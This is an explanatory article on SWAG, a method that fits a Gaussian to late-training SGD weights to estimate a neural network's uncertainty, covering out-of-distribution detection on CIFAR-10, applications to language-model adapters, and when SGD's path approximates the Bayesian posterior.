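# SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian): uncertainty from one training run, and its results on out-of-distribution detection with CIFAR-10

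## Why a trained network needs a measure of its own uncertainty

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) is a method for estimating how far to trust a neural network's predictions. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* as a small addition to ordinary training. SWAG records a network's weights at several points late in a single training run, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and averages the predictions of networks sampled from that distribution. The result can be used to flag images of a kind absent from the training data. Quint (2026) compared methods on this task in *Perturb and Correct*. On the usual measure, SWAG scored highest among the existing methods that need only one training run, but lower than an ensemble of five networks and Quint's new method.

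### From weights to probabilities

An image classifier is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Much of the research on uncertainty uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, among them airplane, bird, cat and truck. For each image the network computes ten numbers, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z₁₀ into probabilities that sum to one:

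p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence.

Training starts from random weights and improves them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small batch of training images, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (gradient of the loss on the batch)

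Here θ is the full set of weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For classifiers the loss is normally the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. Most training runs add weight decay, a further penalty on large weights. Training produces one setting of θ and, as Maddox and colleagues note, does not represent any uncertainty about that setting.

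### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a photograph of a house number. The softmax still assigns probabilities that sum to one across airplane, bird, truck and the other classes, because there is no "none of these" class. The cautious output would be 10% for each class. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) prove that this even split is the best worst-case answer when the training data carry no information about the input.

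Classifiers often give one class a high probability even when the input is unlike their training data. One reason, according to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), is that the softmax uses an exponential, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If one logit is 1 higher than nine others that are all equal, its class gets a probability of 23%. A lead of 5 gives it 94%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.96%. For a CIFAR-10 network, *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median lead of 14.4 over the second-highest logit and a median confidence above 0.99999. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

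Geometry also helps explain why a network can be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Most image networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at its own constant rate, the gaps between logits grow without limit, and the probability of one class approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in any region.

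Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not directly cover images, but the same paper includes measurements on them. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on street-view house numbers, 76.4% on CIFAR-100 (a sister collection with 100 other classes) and 82.5% on noise. This network got 8.9% of its test images wrong, roughly twice the error rate of the networks in Quint's comparison, so the exact figures are dated. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, so it gives some information about whether an image is unfamiliar. But it stayed high, and the noise, which resembles CIFAR-10 least, did not get the lowest value. One later remedy, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class that comes to dominate the others far from the training data.

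### Ambiguous data and undetermined weights

A prediction can be uncertain because the image itself is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The CIFAR-10H dataset contains about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. If thirty people label a blurry animal "cat" and twenty label it "dog", the right prediction is roughly 60% cat and 40% dog, and more training images will not change that.

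The other source is ignorance about which weights are right, known as epistemic uncertainty. More data would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction, and the review *Machine Learning* (2025) ties epistemic uncertainty specifically to a model's parameters after training. It arises because the training data cannot determine all of a large network's weights. As Quint describes, many settings of the weights give nearly identical results on familiar data but behave very differently on data of another kind. A single softmax output can express a 60–40 split over a blurry animal, but it contains no information about the other settings of θ that fit the training data equally well and would have produced a different answer.

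Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the choice of model and input features.

### Averaging over the weights

Bayesian statistics handles undetermined weights by giving every possible setting a probability. The prior, p(θ), holds the probabilities before any data arrive; weight decay amounts to a prior that favours small weights. The posterior, p(θ|D), holds them after the training data D, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

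p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Ordinary training with weight decay searches for a single θ at a peak of the posterior and discards the rest. A Bayesian prediction for the label y of a new image x keeps every setting and weights each one by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

This is the Bayesian model average. In practice one estimates the integral by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing S settings θ₁ to θ_S from the posterior and averaging their predictions:

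p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y|x,θ₁) + … + p(y|x,θ_S)]

If three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 for a clear photograph of a cat, the average is 0.97. If each network instead gives 0.97 to a different class for an image of a house number, no class can average more than 0.35. The average is low only because the networks disagree. Liu and colleagues warn that if all the networks are confident in the same wrong answer, the average will also give that answer a high probability.

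No one can compute the integral exactly for a modern network. It has one dimension per weight, and even a crude grid with two values for each of a million weights would contain 2^1,000,000 points, a number with 301,030 digits. The denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule is an integral of the same size. Monte Carlo sampling avoids the grid but needs draws from the posterior. These are hard to get because the good weight settings lie in many low-loss regions, called basins or modes, separated by high-loss barriers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, once the gold standard for small networks, needs the gradient over the full training set at each step, which Maddox and colleagues call intractable at modern scale.

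Practitioners therefore use approximations such as deep ensembles. A deep ensemble trains several networks, commonly five, independently from different random weights and averages their outputs to make a prediction. The networks tend to settle in different basins of the loss, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit for the method's strong record. An ensemble of five requires five times the training, storage and computation of one network.

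MC dropout and the Laplace approximation each need one training run. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. MC dropout keeps doing this at test time, passes the same image through the network many times and averages the results. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the loss, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it stays flat. A full curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so practical versions simplify it, often by including only the last layer. SWAG also produces a Gaussian, but estimates its spread from the weights visited during training.

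### Calibration and NLL

On familiar data, a network should at least be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a ten-class image classifier had a mean confidence of 98.1% but an accuracy of 92.4% on the same 1,000 images. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

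Calibration alone is a weak standard. CIFAR-10 has equally many images in each class, so a classifier that ignores the image and always gives each class a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the test images is 2.30. Lower is better, and the average falls only when the true labels receive more probability. Liu and colleagues prefer measures of this kind because only the true probabilities minimise them. Measuring calibration and NLL on familiar images doesn't show how a classifier will behave on unfamiliar ones. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a classifier whose confidence matches its accuracy on familiar data can still be confidently wrong once the data change.

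### Detecting unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether a network's uncertainty can help identify images that come from a different source than its training data. In the usual set-up for classifiers, these OOD images also belong to none of the training classes. Images from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A detector computes an uncertainty score for each image and flags those above a threshold. Under the definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a blurry dog is still ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier because "dog" is one of the ten classes.

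Benchmarks split out-of-distribution (OOD) detection by difficulty. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes near OOD, where only the meaning of the image changes, from far OOD, where its visual domain changes as well. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images are near OOD because they also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, in a similar style. Street-view digits are far OOD because both their content and their low-level statistics differ. Some near-OOD images resemble a training class, such as the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, since CIFAR-10 contains trucks. Liu and colleagues concede that splitting probability evenly across the ten classes is not obviously the right output for such images.

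Two numbers summarise a detector, and a made-up example shows how they work. Higher scores mean more uncertainty.

| Images | Uncertainty scores |
|---|---|
| Five CIFAR-10 test images (ID) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Five house numbers (OOD) | 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image has a higher score than a random ID image. The five OOD and five ID images in the table form 25 pairs. The OOD image has the higher score in 23 of them. The two exceptions pair the ID image at 0.60 with the OOD images at 0.40 and 0.50. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

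FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better. The same ten scores can give different values depending on which group counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat the OOD images as positive. The detector must then flag at least 95% of them, which with five images means all five, so the threshold is 0.40. It also flags one of the five ID images, which scores 0.60, so the FPR95 is 20%. Yang and colleagues treat the ID images as positive. The detector must then accept all five ID images, so it accepts every score up to 0.60. That includes two of the five OOD images, at 0.40 and 0.50, so the FPR95 is 40%.

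Papers differ on whether ID or OOD data count as positive, and some are inconsistent across metrics. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) counts ID as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, counts OOD as positive for AUROC but sets the FPR95 threshold so that 95% of the ID data pass. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC stays the same if the groups are swapped and the sign of the scores is reversed. Readers need to check which convention each paper uses before comparing FPR95 figures.

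A good AUROC also does not prove that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the ideal OOD score is the density of OOD images at a given point divided by the density of ID images there, which does not depend on labels. They ranked fourteen methods, including SWAG, first by OOD detection and then by how well each method's epistemic score identified regret, the part of a classifier's error that a perfect model of the labels would avoid. On CIFAR-10H, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD. A method can therefore be among the best at detecting OOD images but poor at identifying which of its errors on ID images are avoidable.

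## How SWAG fits a Gaussian to the path of training

SWAG extends stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). SWA averages the weights that SGD passes through late in training and uses the average as the final network. SWAG computes the same average and also estimates how the weights vary around it.

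### Averaging the path

Ordinary training with SGD lowers the learning rate until the weights barely move, then keeps the final weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that these tend to lie near the edge of a broad region of good weight settings. If the learning rate stays fairly high, SGD keeps moving around the outer part of the region, and the average of the weights along its path lies closer to the middle.

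The procedure begins with a network that has already had most or all of its ordinary training. SGD then continues at a constant learning rate. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training images, SWA adds the current weights θ to a running average:

θ_SWA ← (n × θ_SWA + θ) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of iterates already in the average. A cyclical version lowers the learning rate over a few epochs, records the weights when the rate is lowest, and then jumps back to the high rate. The recorded networks are individually more accurate, but SGD explores less efficiently. The best learning rate was usually between the largest and smallest values of the ordinary schedule.

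With the same number of epochs as ordinary SGD, SWA raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet-28-10, a common image network, from 96.18% to 96.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.82% to 81.46% on CIFAR-100. With 50% more epochs it reached 96.79% and 82.15%, whereas ordinary SGD had stopped improving. In a more extreme experiment, the same network was trained on CIFAR-100 from random weights, at a fixed learning rate of 0.05 for 300 epochs. The individual iterates were only about 65% accurate, but averaging the weights of the iterates from epoch 140 onwards gave a network that was 81.7% accurate.

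Izmailov and colleagues attribute the gain to a mismatch between training and test data. As functions of the weights, training loss and test error have similar shapes but are shifted relative to each other. A point at the edge of the region of low training loss may therefore have a fairly high test error, and a central point is safer. Consistent with this, SWA networks often had a slightly higher training loss than SGD networks but a lower test error. The role of flatness is disputed, however. The same paper cites an argument by Dinh and colleagues that no known measure of flatness can explain on its own why some networks do better on new data.

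Averaging is more useful in high dimensions. A random draw from a two-dimensional Gaussian often lands near the centre, but a draw from a Gaussian with millions of dimensions almost never does, because small deviations in every coordinate add up to a large distance. If SGD iterates behave like such draws, an assumption that the next section examines, almost no single iterate will be near the centre, but the average of many can be.

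Averaging SGD iterates is much older than SWA. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces it to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, and describes a later variant, LAWA, that averages only the latest checkpoints in a rolling window. Before SWA, practitioners sometimes averaged iterates as the learning rate fell, giving recent ones more weight, which performed about as well as ordinary SGD. SWA weighted the iterates equally and used a learning rate high enough to keep them apart.

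### What the average leaves out

Averaging the weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the outputs of the individual networks. Let f(θ) be the probability that a network assigns to one class, and let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ_SWA be the distance of iterate i from the average. For small distances,

f(θᵢ) ≈ f(θ_SWA) + ∇f · Δᵢ

where ∇f is the gradient of f at θ_SWA. The Δᵢ sum to zero, so the gradient terms cancel when one averages over all the iterates. What remains is of order Δ². The difference between two individual networks is ∇f · (Δᵢ − Δⱼ), which does not cancel and is of order Δ.

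Izmailov and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100 with a series of networks from a cyclical schedule. Consecutive networks gave the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images, while the network with averaged weights agreed with the ensemble of all the networks on 95.26%. SWA therefore approximates the ensemble's prediction with a single network, but it loses the information about how much the members disagreed on each image. That disagreement helps to recognise unfamiliar images, and SWAG has to model the spread of the iterates to recover it.

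### A variance for each weight

SWAG keeps two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares. Write m for the first and q for the second. After each epoch,

m ← (n × m + θ) / (n + 1)

q ← (n × q + θ²) / (n + 1)

The squares apply to each weight separately. Both averages start from the pretrained weights θ₀, so θ₀ counts as the first iterate. (The formulas in the main text of Maddox and colleagues leave θ₀ out, but their pseudocode includes it. With more than a hundred iterates the difference is small.) At the end of training, m is the SWA average θ_SWA, and the variance of each weight is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean:

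Σ_diag = diag(q − θ_SWA²)

The notation diag(…) means a matrix with these variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SWAG-Diagonal, the simpler variant of the method, uses the Gaussian N(θ_SWA, Σ_diag), in which each weight varies independently.

SWAG-Diagonal treats the weights as independent, which is a poor assumption for a neural network. Suppose that two weights always move in opposite directions during training, so that their sum stays the same and the network's output hardly changes. Half of the time, a sample from SWAG-Diagonal will move both weights in the same direction, producing a network unlike any on the training path.

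A diagonal matrix also misses large movements that many weights share. If the iterates of a network with a million weights move back and forth along a single line, with every weight contributing equally, the variance along that line is a million times the variance of any one weight. SWAG-Diagonal has only the variance of one weight in every direction, which is a million times too small along the line. Maddox and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real network, where SWAG-Diagonal had almost no variance along the main directions of the full SWAG covariance.

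### Covariances from the last K deviations

A full covariance matrix would record how every pair of weights varies together. For T iterates it is

Σ = (1/(T−1)) × Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ_SWA)(θᵢ − θ_SWA)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a square table with one entry per pair of weights. A network with ten million weights would need 10¹⁴ entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Nearly all of this would be redundant, because T iterates can differ from their average in fewer than T independent directions. The T vectors of deviations contain the same information as the matrix.

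SWAG stores these vectors instead of the matrix, and keeps only the last K of them. The exact deviations from θ_SWA are not available during training, since θ_SWA is known only at the end. SWAG therefore subtracts the running average, just after updating it:

Dᵢ = θᵢ − mᵢ

These vectors form the columns of a matrix D. Once D has K columns, each new column replaces the oldest. The estimated covariance is DDᵀ/(K−1), which Maddox and colleagues call the low-rank part because it has at most K independent directions of variation.

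Using the running average makes early deviations too small. The average already includes the newest iterate, so the recorded deviation is only n/(n+1) of that iterate's distance from the previous average, where n is the number of iterates previously averaged. This halves the deviation for the first iterate after θ₀, but the reduction is under 1% by the 120th. Because SWAG keeps only the last K columns, a long run discards the most distorted ones.

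The final distribution combines the two parts:

N(θ_SWA, ½(Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K−1)))

The factor ½ is there because both parts contain the variance of each weight. Σ_diag consists of these variances, and the diagonal of DDᵀ/(K−1) is a second estimate of them, so the sum counts each variance about twice. But the covariances between weights appear only in the low-rank part, so halving makes them too small by a factor of two. If the two variance estimates agree, every correlation between weights in the final Gaussian is half the correlation computed from the deviations.

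Maddox and colleagues also tested other factors, using a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Factors below 1 gave a lower NLL. The best were 0.5 and 0.25, and 0.5 did better over several repetitions. The right factor may differ in other setups, because the width of the Gaussian also depends on the learning rate. A higher rate generally spreads the iterates further apart, which widens the distribution. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate by the likelihood on held-out validation data.

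### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, K = 3, and the starting point is (1.0, 2.0). The three later iterates are (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1.0, 2.0).

| Iterate | Weights | Running average | Stored deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 2.0) | none |
| θ₁ | (1.2, 1.8) | (1.1, 1.9) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| θ₂ | (0.8, 2.2) | (1.0, 2.0) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| θ₃ | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 2.0) | (0, 0) |

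The final average is (1.0, 2.0). The squares of the first weight are 1.00, 1.44, 0.64 and 1.00, with a mean of 1.02, so its variance is 1.02 − 1.00² = 0.02. The squares of the second weight have a mean of 4.02, so its variance is 4.02 − 2.00² = 0.02.

For the low-rank part, each diagonal entry of DDᵀ is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.05. The off-diagonal entry is 0.1 × (−0.1) + (−0.2) × 0.2 + 0 = −0.05. Dividing by K − 1 = 2 gives variances of 0.025 and a covariance of −0.025. Adding the diagonal part raises the variances to 0.045. Halving everything gives final variances of 0.0225 and a covariance of −0.0125.

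The two weights add up to 3.0 in every iterate, so their correlation is −1. In the fitted Gaussian, it is −0.0125/0.0225, or about −0.56. Comparing the variance of the weights' sum with the variance of their difference shows what happened to the rest of the correlation.

| Distribution | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The four iterates | 0 | 0.08 |
| SWAG-Diagonal | 0.04 | 0.04 |
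| Low-rank part alone | 0 | 0.10 |
| SWAG | 0.02 | 0.07 |

SWAG keeps most of the variation in the difference. The sum never changed during training, but SWAG still lets it vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. This variation comes entirely from the diagonal part of the covariance. If the loss rises steeply when the sum changes, some sampled networks will perform badly.

The diagonal part of the covariance is useful in a large network. With K = 20, the low-rank part alone would restrict all samples to at most 20 directions in a space with millions of dimensions. Every other combination of weights would be fixed, as if the data had determined it exactly. The diagonal part allows some variation in nearly all of these other directions, though it ignores any dependence between weights there.

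Maddox and colleagues measured what each part contributes on familiar test images. The table gives the NLL averaged over three runs, and a lower NLL is better. VGG-16 and PreResNet-164 are two other image networks.

| Data and network | SWA | SWAG-Diagonal | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.262 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.145 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.112 |
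| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.278 | 1.016 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.737 | 0.684 | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.668 | 0.615 | 0.608 |

In five of the six rows, the diagonal part gave most of the improvement over SWA, and the low-rank part added a smaller gain. The exception is the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the most accurate network on the easier dataset. There SWAG-Diagonal did not improve on SWA, and full SWAG was slightly worse than both.

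### The 2019 settings and the choice of K

For the CIFAR experiments, Maddox and colleagues trained each network for 300 epochs and averaged over about 140 iterates, collected once per epoch after epoch 160. They set K to 20, so the low-rank part uses only the last 20 iterates. Most other settings came from the SWA paper, including a constant learning rate of 0.01 for VGG and Wide ResNet. An example command in the released SWAG code starts VGG-16 at a learning rate of 0.05 and changes to 0.01 at epoch 161.

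They varied these settings for other kinds of model. For a recurrent language model, they trained for 500 epochs, then collected iterates over another 100, with K set to 10. They also updated the average after every batch instead of after every epoch, which greatly improved the results.

An experiment on the effect of K, the number of deviations kept, used a smaller network, PreResNet-56, trained on CIFAR-100, and tested SWAG at different points after epoch 161. A low-rank version kept only the last 20 deviations, and another version kept all of them, up to 140. With 30 sampled networks, even the low-rank version matched the accuracy of SWA. Both versions also beat an ensemble of the SGD iterates.

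This is weak evidence that K = 20 is a good setting for estimating uncertainty. SWA has no covariance matrix and was just as accurate, so accuracy is a poor test of whether the covariance is good. It would be more informative to vary K and measure calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Later work on language models includes a test of calibration.

### Starting from a pretrained network

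SWAG starts from a trained network, which someone else may have trained. For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Maddox and colleagues downloaded two pretrained networks and trained them further with SGD for ten epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, collecting weights four times per epoch. SWAG reduced the NLL from 0.909 to 0.830 for DenseNet-161 and from 0.872 to 0.821 for ResNet-152.

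Large language models have billions of weights, so even K extra copies are a burden. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the problem smaller. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W⁰ and learns only a correction:

W = W⁰ + AB

A and B are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank of the adapter. This r is unrelated to K, which limits the rank of SWAG's covariance matrix.

In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied SWAG only to the adapter weights of LLaMA-2-7B. They used r = 8, a constant learning rate equal to half the maximum used in fine-tuning, and 15 sampled models at test time. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, SWA was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning but had a higher NLL. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.2%,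 while the NLL rose from 0.68 to 1.00. Sampling from the SWAG Gaussian lowered the NLL to 0.60 and gave an accuracy of 81.9%. SWAG had a lower NLL than SWA on all four sets and a lower NLL than ordinary fine-tuning on three.

SWAG was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at detecting unfamiliar questions, even though it gave better probabilities on familiar ones. Onal and colleagues scored each question by predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread over the answers. SWAG had a lower AUROC on all four out-of-distribution sets, ranging from 72% to 84%, compared with 78% to 92% for ordinary fine-tuning.

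Adding SWAG's statistics to an adapter also cancels much of the storage the adapter saves. With K = 10, SWAG stores 12 numbers for every adapter weight: the mean, the mean square and ten deviations. *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues, 2025) presents B-LoRA-XS, a method that shrinks the adapter itself. It uses the correction ARB, where A and B are fixed matrices computed from the pretrained weights and R is a small r × r matrix, and fits SWAG only to R. For the language model RoBERTa-large with r = 8 and K = 10, this reduces the stored numbers from 9.4 million to 74,000.

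Marszałek and colleagues also varied K and measured calibration on two language tasks. SWAG on ordinary adapters became steadily worse as K fell, and its calibration error rose markedly at K = 2. B-LoRA-XS worked well with K = 2 or 5 and deteriorated substantially only at K = 0, when it kept no covariances between weights. The covariances therefore matter for calibration in this setting, and the number of deviations needed depends on how one represents the weights.

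A follow-up by Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, compares SWAG with the Laplace approximation inside the same small matrices. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the Laplace version with r = 64 cut LLaMA-2-7B's calibration error from 23.3% to 7.9%. The SWAG version cut it only from 29.9% to 20.5%, although the initial training was nearly identical.

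Dubovik and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then tested whether predictive entropy could separate those sentences from two other collections.

| Method | AUROC, news sentence pairs | AUROC, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 67% | 75% |
| Ordinary adapter with SWAG | 44% | 48% |
| Small-matrix adapter | 70% | 84% |
| Small-matrix adapter with SWAG | 73% | 74% |

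On ordinary adapters, SWAG detected unfamiliar sentences worse than random guessing, with an AUROC below 50%. It raised the average entropy on these sentences from 0.02 to 0.36 for the news pairs and from 0.05 to 0.43 for the reviews, but familiar sentences tended to have even higher entropy. More uncertainty helps detection only if it increases more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In the small-matrix version, SWAG slightly improved detection on one collection and clearly worsened it on the other.

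Researchers still use SWAG with large pretrained models, though it is not a standard choice for adapters. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) fits it to adapters of vision-language models for a privacy attack, replacing the factor ½ with an adjustable scale κ. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) includes it as a baseline for models of weather and other scientific data. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Bayesian methods for adapters, omits SWAG but implements deep ensembles, MC dropout, the Laplace approximation and several newer methods.

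## When the path of SGD resembles a posterior, and when it does not

SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights SGD visits late in training. This Gaussian approximates the posterior well only if SGD visits weight settings roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, which the algorithm doesn't guarantee. SGD's path spreads out because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, whereas the posterior is spread out because the data leave the weights uncertain. The two spreads match under certain conditions, which are easiest to see with a single weight.

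### One weight

Let the average loss per training example be L(θ) = ½hθ², which has its minimum at zero. The curvature h determines how steeply the loss rises on either side. The exact gradient is hθ, but a batch gives hθ + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance s². One step of SGD with learning rate η is then

θ_new = θ − η(hθ + ε) = (1 − ηh)θ − ηε

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh and adds new noise. The new error is independent of the current weight, so the variance V of the weight changes as follows:

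V_new = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

After many steps the variance stops changing. Setting V_new = V and solving gives

V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

When ηh is small, this is about ηs²/(2h). When ηh is above 2, every step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it began, so SGD diverges.

The posterior depends on the total loss over all N examples. With a flat prior, which favours no value of θ, it is proportional to exp(−NL) = exp(−½Nhθ²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(Nh). For small ηh, the two variances are equal when

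η = 2/(Ns²)

Suppose N = 50,000, s² = 0.01 and h = 10. The matching learning rate is 0.004, which gives SGD a variance of 2.04 × 10⁻⁶, close to the posterior variance of 2.00 × 10⁻⁶. At a learning rate of 0.05, SGD would have a variance of 33 × 10⁻⁶, about 17 times the posterior variance.

### Noise that depends on curvature

The learning rate at which SGD's spread matches the posterior's does not depend on the curvature h. In a network with many weights, one rate can therefore suit every direction, provided the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions. SGD then spreads widely in directions where the loss is flat and narrowly where it curves sharply, as the posterior does.

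Real gradient noise is not equally strong everywhere. It comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and these tend to be larger where the loss is steeper. For a model that describes the data correctly, the noise variance at the minimum is proportional to the curvature. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call this approximation somewhat crude for neural networks but note that theorists often use it. Substituting s² = ch, where c is a constant, gives

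V = ηc / (2 − ηh) ≈ ηc/2

When the learning rate is small, the spread of SGD's iterates no longer depends on the curvature of the loss. They spread equally in every direction, so they no longer follow the shape of the posterior.

The table compares two directions, one 100 times as steep as the other, with N = 10,000 and η = 0.001. The average noise variance over the two directions is 0.2 in both SGD columns, so 0.001 is the matching learning rate. All variances in the table are in millionths.

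| Curvature | Posterior | SGD, equal noise | SGD, noise proportional to curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

With noise proportional to curvature, the variance is about 50 times too small in the flat direction and two times too large in the steep one.

A high learning rate makes the shape of the SGD distribution match the posterior less well. The exact variance is larger than the small-rate approximation by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh), which is 2 at ηh = 1 and 20 at ηh = 1.9. This factor grows with h, so the extra variance is concentrated in the steepest directions, where the posterior is narrowest. SWAG is prone to this problem because it uses a fairly high learning rate to keep the iterates apart.

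### The general result

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the distribution of the iterates for any number of weights. They made four assumptions:

1. The gradient noise is Gaussian.
2. Its covariance is the same throughout the region that SGD explores.
3. The steps are small enough to treat SGD as a continuous process.
4. The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

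They also took the noise to be present in every direction. Under these conditions the iterates settle into a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C

Here H is the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures), B is the batch size, and C is the covariance of the gradient noise for a single example. With one weight, C/B is s², and the equation reduces to V = ηs²/(2h). Liu, Ziyin and Ueda later solved the version with finite steps, which has an extra term and does not require Gaussian noise. The stronger assumptions are therefore that the noise is constant and the loss is quadratic.

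Mandt and colleagues then chose the learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the SGD distribution to the posterior. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. The best rate is

η* = 2 (B/N) (d / tr C)

where d is the number of weights and tr C is the sum of their noise variances. This is the one-weight formula with s² replaced by its average over all weights. It gives the best single rate, but the match can still be poor: the last column of the table above already uses it.

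A better match requires a different step size in each direction. If the matrix (2B/N)C⁻¹ replaces the learning rate, SGD takes smaller steps where the noise is stronger, and under the four assumptions its iterates come from the exact posterior. But a full matrix is impractical for a large network.

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on linear and logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum. The measured covariance of the iterates closely matched the prediction. The table shows the KL divergence between the SGD distribution and the posterior on three datasets.

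| Dataset | Features | One learning rate | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 11 | 18.7 | 0.7 |
| Protein structure | 8 | 1000.9 | 1.8 |
| Skin segmentation | 3 | 0.471 | 0.005 |

Even for a model with about ten weights, SGD with the best single learning rate can be far from the posterior, although the theory correctly predicts where SGD goes.

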